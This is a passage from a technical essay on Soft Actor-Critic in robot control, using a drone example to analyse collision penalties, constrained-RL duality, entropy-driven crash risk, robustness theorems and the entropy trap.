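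The tolerated risk is the gain divided by the penalty, so doubling the reward for progress doubles the tolerated risk. This risk is per decision, not per flight. On a course with ten such shortcuts, each with a 1.9% risk, the optimal drone crashes on about 17% of flights. Discounting also raises the tolerated risk per decision, to about 5.5% at γ = 0.99 if the collision comes 100 steps after the decision.

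All this assumes the critic is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which also uses a collision penalty of 100 as its example, adds that an agent may choose a collision because its value function extrapolates poorly.

### Raising the penalty

The obvious reply is to make the penalty so large that no shortcut is worth the risk. There is a theorem behind this reply. The proof in *Safe Value Functions* covers robots with deterministic dynamics and shows that some finite penalty is always enough: above it, every optimal policy avoids failure from every recoverable state, and is also the best of the policies that do. Larger penalties keep this property. A sufficient threshold is

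p* = [ R (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here T is the largest number of steps for which the robot can delay an unavoidable failure, and R is the most reward it can collect per step during that delay. R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead to a recoverable state, R_in is the lowest reward for one that does, and V_min is the lowest value of any recoverable state. The formula ensures that every state from which failure is unavoidable has a lower value than every recoverable state.

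Suppose the drone earns at most 0.1 per step, and R_in and V_min are zero. In the earlier example of the drone heading for the wall, full braking can delay the impact by at most 0.75 seconds, or 75 steps, so the threshold is about 12. The penalty of ten in the running example is just below this. If the drone instead has too little battery to reach a landing place but can fly for another ten seconds, T is 1,000 steps and the threshold is about 234,000. If the designer can identify the earliest point at which failure is certain, penalising the drone at that point helps.

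The penalty needed for safety also depends on how the reward is defined. In the same paper's satellite simulation, any positive penalty made the policy safe when the satellite earned a reward only for reaching the target orbit. The penalty had to be at least 111 times the reward when the satellite earned it for being near the right position at any speed.

A real drone doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Its critic is a neural network, and it is an open question whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case. Gusts also make it impossible for any policy to rule out a crash. Suppose every crossing of the room carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk of a crash, and the designer has set the penalty at 20,000 to discourage shortcuts. Each crossing then has an expected penalty of 20, so if the reward for reaching the goal is 15, the best policy is to hover at the start.

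Large penalties are also hard to learn from. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, warns that they can amplify gradient variance and produce over-cautious policies. *ROSARL* (2023) replaces the hand-picked penalty with an estimate updated during training, but the policy still weighs that penalty against other rewards.

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) derive the penalty from the reward itself. Each violation multiplies the current reward and the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1, so the robot loses a share of its current and future reward. They show that adding a constant η to the reward is then the same as adding the survival probability, weighted by η, to the objective, and they build a version of SAC on this objective. But the survival probability does not control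 the cumulative cost, which can grow without bound while the probability stays fixed, as a problem with two states and two actions shows. They also claim no guarantee for individual actions.

### When a fixed penalty reproduces a cost limit

Let J_r be a policy's return, J_c its expected cost and d the cumulative-cost limit. The multiplier method that SAC uses for its entropy target works here too:

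L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d )

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. Choosing a penalty by hand is therefore the same as choosing λ by hand, and the question is whether some λ gives the policy the designer wanted.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for some penalty weight λ*, the best penalised value equals the best value achievable under the cost limit d. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy's cost is strictly below the limit. A policy's return and cost are both linear in its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends on each state and action. The set of possible occupation measures is convex, so for any two policies and any weighting, there is a third policy whose return and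 cost are the weighted averages of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of d, which means that at each such limit a straight line can touch the curve without crossing it. The slope of that line is λ*.

However, the penalised and constrained problems can have the same optimal value but different optimal policies. Suppose the shortcut gains 2 and carries a 5% risk of a crash, and the limit is a 1% crash rate. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on 20% of flights. With a penalty below 40, the optimal penalised policy always takes the shortcut and crashes on 5% of flights. Above 40, it never takes it. At exactly 40, the two routes are worth the same, so every mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the shortcut. The theorem holds with λ* = 40, but it doesn't help find the 20% policy. *Safe Value Functions* contains a two-action example with the same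 structure. A limit of zero is the exception, because the problem then reduces to an ordinary one restricted to recoverable states.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which only the policy can be random. A robot must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place. Depending on the reward weights, the best policy ignores both regions or stays in one of them permanently, except at one balanced setting, where every policy earns the same total reward. The proposed method keeps adjusting the weights while the robot operates, so that it switches between policies. The requirements are then met on average over time, though none of the policies it switches between meets them by itself.

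SAC's entropy bonus breaks such ties, because each penalty has a unique soft-optimal policy. If the two routes are two actions and the temperature α is 0.2, a penalty of 45.5 makes the drone take the shortcut 20% of the time, as required. At α = 0.5, the same penalty makes it take the shortcut 37% of the time, with a crash rate of 1.8%, so the right penalty depends on the temperature.

Randomness may not be needed. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, show that deterministic policies suffice when states are continuous and no single state has positive probability. Gusts and varied starting positions make this condition plausible for a drone. The drone could then take the shortcut only from the 20% of starting positions where it helps most. Rozada and colleagues, too, warn that knowing λ* may not be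 enough to recover the policy.

The equivalence can fail outright in two situations that matter for robots:

- **Uncertain dynamics.** *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie in a range and the limit must hold in the worst case. The duality gap is then non-zero, and it closes when the range shrinks to a point. A drone trained in simulation for an uncertain real world is in this position.
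- **A restricted policy class.** Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to networks that can imitate any policy to within ε, with an error in the occupation measure of at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. A single squashed Gaussian cannot imitate "left or right but never the middle", so the convexity behind the theorem may be lost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show what can happen then. They minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Every penalty weight under 1 gives x = π/2, which ignores the limit, and every weight over 1 gives x = 0, which overshoots it at a high cost.

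Even where a good λ exists, the designer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search over penalty weights that took seven full training runs for a network that had to be 50% sparse. They also object that lowering a penalty weight is less visible than loosening a stated limit, because it passes for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and concede that a limit met in training may not hold on new data. A single weight may also not be enough. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) gave each obstacle its own weight in a navigation experiment. The weight ended lowest for an easily avoided obstacle in the centre and highest for one near the goal that forced a long detour. Lagrangian SAC automates the search by raising λ while the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise.

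### Some probability on every action

The crashes discussed so far come from shortcuts whose reward outweighs the expected collision penalty. The entropy bonus also causes crashes that gain no reward, because the soft-optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability density, proportional to exp(Q/α).

Suppose a quarter of the drone's command range is hazardous. Every hazardous command lowers the soft Q-value by a penalty p, and all other commands are equally good. The probability of sampling a hazardous one is

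0.25 e^(−p/α) / ( 0.75 + 0.25 e^(−p/α) )

| p/α | Hazard sampled, per step | At least once in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.011% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.0015% | 0.75% |
| 15 | 0.00001% | 0.005% |

The table can be read in SAC's favour, because the risk falls exponentially with the penalty, so for a fixed α a moderately larger penalty makes it negligible. The example is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the drone stays next to the pillar for all 500 steps and that every hazardous command causes a crash. At 100 commands a second, a drone flying at 3 m/s travels 3 cm during one stray command, though at ten commands a second it would travel 30 cm.

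*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for finite sets of states and actions and deterministic dynamics. With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the sampled policy exactly safe, although one can without the bonus. A large enough penalty still pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen δ. But δ applies to a single step, and the first row of the table shows that a small δ per step can give little protection over a whole flight. The paper also shows that a high enough temperature α outweighs any fixed penalty, so the penalty has to grow with α.

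Automatic tuning usually sets α, using a rule that does not treat the crash penalty specially. With a penalty of 10, a drift in α from 1 to 2 moves the example from the third row of the table to the first. Raising the penalty also narrows the policy near the pillar, which lowers its average entropy, and the tuner then raises α in every state to restore that average. In a task where the crash penalty is the only reward, multiplying it by ten would multiply the final α by ten and leave the policy unchanged, as long as the entropy constraint is binding.

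Tuning can also lower the hazard probability. In the quarter-hazard example, a policy that avoids the hazard completely can still have an entropy of log 1.5, or 0.41, far above the default target of −1. If every state were like this one, α would fall towards zero and the hazard probability with it. But the same α applies to the whole flight, and if most of the flight requires precise commands, α rises until the policy's average entropy reaches the target.

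The squashed Gaussian also gives every action some probability. If μ stays three standard deviations from the edge of the hazard, a sampled command crosses the edge 0.13% of the time, and at least one does so on 49% of 500-step flights. At four standard deviations, this happens on 1.6% of flights.

### The mean action

Switching off the noise after training removes this risk, but the executed policy is then tanh(μ), which the critic never evaluated.

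Suppose the pillar covers the middle 10% of a command range from −1 to 1, and all other commands are equally good. For simplicity, let the policy be uniform over some interval. If it spreads over the whole range, it hits the pillar 10% of the time and has entropy log 2, for a total of −0.1p + α log 2. If it uses only the free commands on one side, it never hits the pillar and scores α log 0.9. Spreading wins when

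p/α < 10 log(2/0.9) ≈ 8

The spread policy is centred on 0, which points straight at the pillar. At p/α = 7, the critic has evaluated a policy that collides 10% of the time, but the drone executes the centre action and collides every time. Restricting the policy to intervals causes these collisions. An unrestricted soft-optimal policy at the same ratio would hit the pillar 0.01% of the time.

A squashed Gaussian does worse than the uniform policy on this problem. With the best μ and σ for each option, the switch from spreading to choosing a side comes at a ratio of about 19 instead of 8. A bell curve has no sharp edge, so it must give up more entropy to stay clear of the pillar on one side. A wide Gaussian centred on the pillar benefits from the tanh distortion that *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* describes. Just below the switch, the sampled commands hit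 the pillar only about 5% of the time, but the mean action hits it every time. With its default entropy target, SAC would lower α if this situation arose everywhere, so the danger is greatest when the situation is rare and other states keep α high.

Massiani and colleagues prove that the most probable action of the soft-optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. This result does not cover tanh(μ). *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that tanh(μ) is a different action, even though Stable Baselines 3, a widely used software library, labels it the "mode".

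A policy can use both routes without spreading its commands. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) includes a hand-designed policy with one narrow Gaussian in each state. On the approach to an obstacle, the Gaussian's mean amplifies any small sideways deviation, which sends some paths left and others right. By the paper's formulas, the mean has no sideways component exactly on the centre line, so a noise-free run from there goes straight through the obstacle. A one-millimetre deviation would grow by about 70% per step and carry the robot clear, so sensor noise would prevent this collision, but not one caused by a policy whose sideways mean stays near zero over a whole region in front of the obstacle.

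Little theory exists on the general size of the gap. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) proves that for some problems, policy parameters that are optimal with noise return at least 0.28 L σ √k less than the best noise-free policy once the noise is off. Here σ is the noise level, k is the number of action dimensions, and L measures how sharply the return can change with the action, so a pillar makes L large. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that in simulated tests with a cost limit, turning off the noise changed both cost and return, and changed them more at higher noise levels. Turning off the noise usually doesn't lower returns. In the tests of *Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), it rarely hurt and sometimes helped, especially on humanoids that could not recover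 from a fall. This explains the habit of executing the mean, but the evidence comes from tasks with few symmetrical choices.

Gaussian policies get stuck when they face such choices. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested SAC, TD3 and PPO with four goals placed symmetrically around the start, and found that all three failed to represent the separate directions. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a Gaussian policy trained with PPO barely moved because the pulls towards opposite goals cancelled out. If there were a pillar at the goals' midpoint, the same behaviour would result in a collision.

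Richer policy classes remove this fault. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) extends SAC to a mixture of several Gaussians, each with its own temperature. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several refinement steps and can represent a distribution with many peaks. Either policy could put its probability on both sides of the pillar and almost none on it. But neither has a single mean worth executing, so the drone would have to choose its action another way. It could sample one, but then every action would again have a small probability, including those that hit the pillar. It could instead sample several and pick the one with the highest critic value, but that depends on the critic being right about the pillar. Under both policies, the collision penalty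 would still be traded off against other rewards.

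## Theory and tests: when entropy makes a policy robust and when it misleads

The collision rates calculated so far apply to a drone flying in the world it trained in. Real rooms differ from simulated ones, and researchers have long suspected that the entropy bonus prepares a policy for the difference, because a policy trained on many routes should cope better when something has moved. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved this for some kinds of change. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, showed that the same bonus can also lead a policy into states it cannot recover from.

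### A worst case over rewards

Robust reinforcement learning replaces the expected return with a worst case. An imagined adversary looks at the policy and picks the most damaging change from a set of allowed changes. The policy is then judged by the return that remains:

max over π, min over (p̃, r̃) in the allowed set, of E[ Σₜ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here p̃ and r̃ are the changed dynamics and reward. The guarantee is only as useful as the set is relevant.

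In the simplest version, the adversary can change only the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that reward plus entropy is exactly the worst-case return over all rewards of the form

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − α log q(a|s)

where q can be any policy. The proof is short. For actions drawn from π, the average of −log q is smallest when q equals π, and it is then the entropy of π. The worst case is therefore E[r] plus α times the entropy, which is SAC's objective.

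Eysenbach and Levine (2021) give an example with two actions, rewards of 2 and 1, and α = 1. The best policy chooses the first action 73% of the time and has a worst-case return of 2.31 over the set of rewards it is robust to. Under the original reward, the same policy earns 1.73, and no policy can earn more than 2. The worst-case return is higher because each reward in the set adds −log q to the original, and −log q is never negative when there are finitely many actions. Every reward in the set is therefore at least as high as the original, which is not in the set. They state that maximum-entropy training is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

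With continuous commands, q is a probability density and can exceed 1, so the adversary can lower some rewards. Lowering the reward by D across a window of commands of width w requires a density of e^(D/α) there. A density cannot integrate to more than 1, so w can be at most e^(−D/α). Suppose α = 0.2 and a new pillar blocks a tenth of a command range from −1 to 1. The set then allows a penalty of at most 0.32 across the blocked commands. A penalty of 10 would fit only on a window about 10⁻²² wide, so a collision penalty of that size that the designer left out of the reward is far outside the set.

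The 2019 paper also covers tasks where a policy has to keep trying until it finds an unknown goal. If p(τ) is the probability that path τ is the right one, the policy that needs the fewest attempts on average chooses each path with probability proportional to √p(τ). Under some conditions, maximum-entropy training finds this policy. This is a good reason for randomness in a search task, but not when a failed attempt destroys the drone.

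### A worst case over dynamics

A gust, a weak motor or a heavier battery changes the dynamics and leaves the reward alone. The 2021 theorem allows the adversary to replace the training dynamics p with any p̃ that satisfies

E[ Σₜ log ∬ p(s′|sₜ, a′) / p̃(s′|sₜ, a′) da′ ds′ ] ≤ ε

The ratio is large wherever an outcome that was common in training becomes rare after the change. The bound ε limits how much the adversary can change over a whole flight. Because this limit applies to an average, the adversary can concentrate most of the change in a few states, such as those beside the pillar.

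The theorem requires a positive reward r, and SAC has to train on a "pessimistic" version of it:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H[ s′ | s, a ]

T is the number of steps, and H[s′|s, a] is the entropy of the next state. If J(π; r̄) is the reward-plus-entropy objective with this reward and α = 1, the published bound is

worst-case return ≥ exp( J(π; r̄) + log T )

The proof first rewrites the return under p̃ as a return under p, with each flight weighted by how much more or less likely it is under p̃. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality twice leaves the average log reward minus the sum of log(p/p̃), so a change in dynamics can be treated as a change in reward. The proof then turns the limit on the adversary into a penalty with weight 1. Minimising over all possible changes gives the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the next state, by a similar argument to the reward-only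 case.

The published inequality omits a constant, because turning the limit into a penalty should also subtract ε inside the exponential. Take a one-step task with a single state and two actions that both earn 1. The return is 1 whatever the adversary does, but the published lower bound for a uniform policy is 2. Subtracting ε, which is log 2 here, gives exactly 1. For a fixed ε, the correction does not change which policy is best, so SAC still maximises a lower bound on a worst case. But allowing the adversary a larger set of changes lowers the guaranteed return.

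Eysenbach and Levine also show that, with finitely many actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy, so they recommend a larger α for more robustness. With continuous commands, entropy can be negative. A drone at SAC's default target has an entropy of −3 per step, so the same formula would give no guarantee. But according to their appendix, raising α for a given reward function shrinks the set of rewards the policy is robust to.

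The set leaves out some ordinary disturbances. In the paper's example with Gaussian noise, the adversary can push the next state sideways only if it also increases the noise. Pushing without changing the noise makes the divergence infinite, so a steady crosswind is not covered. A new wall is also not covered, because it gives zero probability to movements that were possible in training, which makes the ratio p/p̃ infinite.

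### The robustness experiments

In the experiments, SAC did better than the theorem requires, since several of the tests involved changes outside the set.

The test closest to the drone's task was a 48-step, two-dimensional navigation problem with a penalty of 10 for entering marked regions. SAC's policy had low entropy near those regions and higher entropy in the open. Eysenbach and Levine then added an L-shaped obstacle that was absent during training. SAC's policy often found a way around it, while a policy trained without the entropy bonus always hit it. With Gaussian noise added, the second policy got past the obstacle, but only by entering the penalized regions. This is good evidence that SAC learns where it can act randomly without incurring a penalty, which adding a fixed amount of noise cannot achieve.

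A similar test used a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. With three 3 cm blocks added across the usual path, SAC's policy often pushed the puck around them, while a version trained with almost no entropy bonus nearly always collided. In another test, the puck jumped in a random direction after 20 steps, and only the policy with the largest α coped with large jumps. On a peg-insertion task, an optimiser searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Policies trained with and without the entropy bonus succeeded nearly every time for small displacements, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that. When the robots' masses changed, SAC with a large α did at least as well, averaged over five seeds, as two methods designed for robustness.

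Their test of robustness to reward changes, on four simulated robots, is weaker evidence because the worst-case score was the sum of r − log π, which is SAC's training objective up to the weight on entropy. SAC would therefore be expected to score higher than a method trained on reward alone, as it did.

Massiani and colleagues report that combining entropy with failure penalties lets a policy operate safely under stronger action noise than it was trained with. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) found that policies trained with entropy were better at controlling chaotic systems through noisy sensors. The paper links this to measures of the network's complexity, such as how sharply its output responds to changes in its parameters.

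It is harder to make a policy robust to obstacles that appear in new places. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the entropy of the actions, which SAC rewards, from the entropy of the states visited. For example, a drone that varies its commands widely at every step but flies down the same side of the room on every flight has high action entropy and low state entropy. The paper's theory suggests that action entropy protects against an adversary with local information, while state entropy protects against changes planned with knowledge of the whole task. In its experiments, a state-entropy bonus improved performance when obstacles moved, without making it worse under small, uniform disturbances.

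### From worst-case return to collisions

Suppose a completed flight earns a return of 20 and a crashed flight earns 0. A robustness theorem that guaranteed an average return of at least 18 in the worst case would be an excellent result, but it would still allow one flight in ten to crash. To bound collisions using a bound on return, the designer would have to know how much return every safe flight earns and set the reward so that a crash loses nearly all of it.

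The conversion to the pessimistic reward makes matters worse because it almost erases the designer's penalty for a crash. Applied in reverse, the theorem implies that SAC trained on an ordinary reward r bounds the worst case of a different reward, exp(T r), when the noise in the dynamics is the same everywhere and α = 1. On a flight of T = 1,000 steps, a step that earns 0.1 then counts as e^100, and a crash that earns −10 counts as e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The drone still loses the reward it would have earned on the rest of the flight.

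The designer also does not choose the set of changes. The set's size depends on how random the policy is, which in turn depends on the temperature, the reward and the stage of training. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their set differs from the standard ones in robust control and that the policy may not be robust to those. An engineer who needs a drone to tolerate a 2 m/s crosswind cannot specify that requirement directly in SAC.

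The obstacle experiments also used sampled actions. Much of the benefit came from having many routes, some of which the new obstacle did not block. A drone that executes the mean action after training flies one route from each starting point, so it may lose that benefit. If it keeps sampling, it sometimes finds a way round the obstacle and sometimes hits it.

### The entropy trap

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the Q-function can outweigh the entropy term when one action is clearly better than the others. Zhang and colleagues found that this can fail because SAC's Q-function itself includes future entropy, so an action that is clearly better in reward can have the lower soft Q-value.

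Their toy problem begins with one decision, a command between −1 and 1. Any negative command leads to a good state, and any other command leads to a doomed one. In the good state, a command between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −20. In the doomed state, every command earns −1. A policy that maximises reward chooses the good state and then a command near zero.

The soft value of a state under the best policy is α log Z, where Z is the integral of exp(Q/α) over all commands. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the value of heading for each state is:

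good: 0.99 × log( 0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰ ) = −0.603

doomed: 0.99 × log( 2 e⁻¹ ) = −0.304

The doomed state has the higher soft value because the policy can be completely random there. The exact soft-optimal policy would still choose the good state about 43% of the time. SAC's single Gaussian must concentrate on one side, and when Zhang and colleagues trained it, its mean went to the middle of the doomed half, so the mean action would fail every time. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

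The trap depends on the temperature. Ignoring the tiny chance of missing the corridor, SAC prefers the doomed state when

R_good − R_doomed < α log( W_doomed / W_good )

where R is the reward in each state and W is the width of the range of commands that earns it. In the toy problem, the left side is 2 and the right side is log 10, or 2.3. Below α ≈ 0.87 the preference reverses, and at α = 0.2 the soft-optimal policy chooses the good state more than 99.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a lower temperature is no general cure, because multiplying all the rewards by the new α restores the trap.

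The toy problem also relies on an unusual reward, with a penalty of 20 for missing the corridor and 1 for being doomed. If both penalties are 1, the good state's soft value rises to 0.185 and the trap disappears. Drones usually receive the same penalty for every crash, so this exact trap is unlikely to arise from crash penalties alone.

However, a delay before the crash can create one. Suppose the drone must choose between a narrow gap and a fast approach to the wall. In the gap, it must keep a single command within a window 0.2 wide for 50 steps. On the fast approach, it is soon moving too fast to stop, and for the next 50 steps every command in the full range ends in the same crash. At α = 0.2, the approach earns 0.46 more entropy bonus per step, or about 18 in total after discounting. The crash penalty of 10 is worth only about 6 when discounted over 50 steps. Unless the gap leads to about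 12 more in reward, the soft-optimal policy favours the crash.

The entropy bonus rewards varied commands equally whether all of them are safe or none of them matters because the drone has already lost control. High entropy is a safety margin only in the first case.

### Traps at any state

Zhang and colleagues prove that the toy problem generalises. For any Markov decision process and any state s in it, adding a few states can make the soft-optimal policy at s match any chosen distribution without changing the policy that maximises reward.

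The construction, which they call an *entropic bifurcation extension*, puts a new intermediate state between s and each state that can follow it. At the intermediate state, one interval of commands leads on to the original next state. Another interval leads to a new terminal state with a poor reward. Suppose the intervals have widths w₁ and w₂ and soft Q-values Q₁ and Q₂. The soft value of the intermediate state is then

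V = α log( w₁ e^(Q₁/α) + w₂ e^(Q₂/α) )

The builder can set V to any number by choosing the widths and the terminal reward. For the soft-optimal policy at s to equal a chosen π, the soft Q-values there must equal α log π(a|s) plus a constant. If the constant is chosen to keep the soft value of s the same, the rest of the problem is unaffected. A small extra reward for continuing offsets the discount on the added step, so the reward-optimal policy doesn't change.

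Applying the construction at every state can make the soft-optimal policy as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. A maximum-entropy method that works as intended converges to this policy even with good exploration and enough data.

It is an existence result and doesn't establish how common such traps are on real robots. The builder can also choose the width of the intervals. With commands limited to the range −1 to 1, random failure can raise a state's soft value at most α log 2 above its true value, but narrowing the corridor can lower the soft value of a good state without limit. This can happen on a robot without an adversarial designer if a good route requires precision after the point where the policy chooses it.

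### Six control tasks

Zhang and colleagues then compared SAC with PPO on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. SAC used a fixed temperature of 0.2, and PPO had no entropy bonus.

| Task | What the policy controls | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | steering and throttle of a fast car that can skid off a curved path | PPO |
| Quadrotor | the speeds of four rotors, to follow a path | PPO |
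| OpenCat | eight joints of a small four-legged robot | PPO |
| Acrobot | one elbow torque, to swing up and balance a two-link arm | SAC |
| Obstacle2D | moves in a plane to a goal behind a wall | SAC |
| Hopper | joint torques of a one-legged robot | SAC |

SAC learned the quadrotor task well when the policy controlled only overall thrust and one tilting torque, but it always failed when the policy controlled all four rotor speeds, a version on which PPO succeeded. The running example, in which the policy commands only velocities, is closer to the easier version. Giving the policy an easier control task may help SAC as much as changing the algorithm.

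To find out why SAC failed, Zhang and colleagues trained a second critic on the same replayed data but left the entropy term out of its targets. They then compared the two critics at a state where the car was about to leave its path. The soft critic gave high values to a broad region of commands, and SAC's action at the centre of that region steered the car further off. The critic without entropy gave its highest values to a small region of commands that braked and steered the car back, and PPO's action was in that region. For the quadrotor, the soft critic gave higher values to too little thrust to stay up, while the other critic gave higher values to more thrust on the rear rotor. In both cases, the replay buffer already contained enough information to find a better action.

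On Hopper, the same distortion helped. SAC leaned the robot further forward than the actions the reward-only critic rated highest would have, and this risky posture led to faster hopping later. The distortion also helped on Acrobot, where PPO's policy narrowed too early and never learned to hold the arm upright.

Obstacle2D is the only one of the six tasks with a collision penalty. The agent starts at (0, 0), the goal is at (3, 0), and a wall at x = 2 extends two units to either side. A single move can clear the wall. Reaching the goal earns 500, hitting the wall loses 200, and each step towards the goal earns a little. PPO moved up to the wall and stayed there, because its exploration shrank before it had tried the way round. SAC went around and scored 501.98 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.62, so it can have had almost no collisions in those evaluations. The trade-off between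 reward and entropy predicts this result, as the penalty was a thousand times the temperature and the way round was wide. SAC's advantage over PPO was in finding the goal, since PPO's policy earned a poor return without hitting anything.

### What repairs the trap, and what does not

A temperature of 0.2 may have been wrong for the hard tasks, so Zhang and colleagues also ran SAC with automatic temperature and a modified version called SAC-AdaEnt. The table gives average returns with standard deviations, and higher returns are better.

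| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Automatically tuning the temperature α helped the car somewhat but made the quadrotor and the hopper worse, and it did not outperform PPO on the hard tasks. It would probably fix the toy problem, where the trapped policy is far more random than the default target, so α would fall until the good state became preferable. On a robot, the critical states may be only a small part of the average that sets α.

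SAC-AdaEnt trains a soft critic and a critic without entropy, and chooses between them at each state. It samples several actions from the current policy and scores them with each critic. If the two lists of values are similar enough, the policy update uses the soft critic. Otherwise it uses the critic without entropy, although the policy still receives a bonus for the entropy of its current action. The change roughly halved the quadrotor's shortfall and left performance on Obstacle2D almost the same. The vehicle results vary too much between seeds for five runs to establish the size of the improvement. Soft Q-learning, the older maximum-entropy method, had the same weakness and benefited from the same change.

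This is better evidence about entropy than the comparison with PPO, which also differs from SAC in how it collects and uses data. Zhang and colleagues do not offer SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because a proper comparison of the critics needs their values across the whole action range, which is unrealistic with many action dimensions. The similarity measure, the cosine of the angle between the two critics' lists of values, is also crude. If the soft critic gives two actions −100 and −101 and the other critic gives them −101 and −100, the similarity is 0.99995 even though the critics disagree about which action is better.

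Zhan and colleagues use separate critics for reward and entropy, but this would not remove the trap, because the policy update adds the two back together with weight α. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, the version of SAC they started from had a return of 10,829. Multiplying its negative entropy target by 20 raised the return to 11,455. Adding separate critics raised it to 11,786, and adding an entropy budget for the whole trajectory raised it to 12,542. With a multiplier of 30, the full method's return fell to 11,747.

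If the base target was the usual −1 per action dimension, a multiplier of 20 would require keeping each command within a window about 2 × 10⁻⁹ wide. The policy would hardly ever become that narrow, so α would keep falling and the entropy bonus would almost vanish late in training. On a robot that falls easily, SAC seems to benefit from entropy early in training and from losing most of it later.

SAC does not always fail at precise control. The FastSAC humanoid controllers worked on real robots, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that maximum-entropy methods cannot handle delicate dynamics. Results on Hopper also differ between laboratories, with SAC beating PPO in tests by Zhang and colleagues and PPO slightly ahead in tests by Zhan and colleagues.

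### Wide margins and narrow corridors

Entropy can make a policy robust or mislead it because SAC prefers states where many commands have similar soft Q-values. Whether this preference protects a drone depends on what surrounds the good route.

In an open room with one pillar, most commands are safe at most moments, and a drone that drifts off course can correct itself. A policy that stays where many commands work therefore keeps away from the pillar, so a gust or a small error in the model reduces its clearance without causing a crash. The navigation and peg-insertion tests also left room for several strategies to succeed, as did Obstacle2D, where the way round the wall was wide.

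The situation reverses if the drone has to hold a precise line for many steps through a gap between pillar and wall. The policy earns less entropy bonus on each of those steps, so the longer the corridor and the narrower the range of acceptable commands, the larger the reward at the far end must be for the policy to favor that route. Direct control of rotor speeds poses the same problem even in empty air, because only a small set of speeds keeps the drone level and many others tip it into a fall that it cannot stop.

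SAC's bias toward states that allow many commands is useful when it makes a drone detour around a narrow gap, since the detour is often safer. The bias is dangerous when the alternative to the gap is a state that allows many commands only because a crash is already unavoidable. A larger crash penalty helps in both cases. So does a penalty applied as soon as the drone can no longer stop, because it leaves no delay in which entropy can accumulate.

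Most flights combine open stretches with a few that require precision. Automatic tuning lowers α when the replay buffer is mostly open air, which weakens the trap at the gap. When nearly every step requires precision, it raises α and strengthens the trap. This would be consistent with the quadrotor results, where automatic tuning did worse than a fixed temperature of 0.2.

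## Experiments on how Soft Actor-Critic explores

A critic can learn that the space in front of a pillar is dangerous only if the drone has been there. The noise in the drone's commands affects where it goes during training, and experiments since 2020 suggest that the timing of this noise can matter more than its size.

### Shaking without travelling

At every control step, SAC draws a random number ε for each command and executes tanh(μ + σε). The policy network sets the width σ separately for each state, so the drone can fly with almost no noise beside the pillar and with more noise in the open. But the draws at successive steps are independent, so they form *white noise*.

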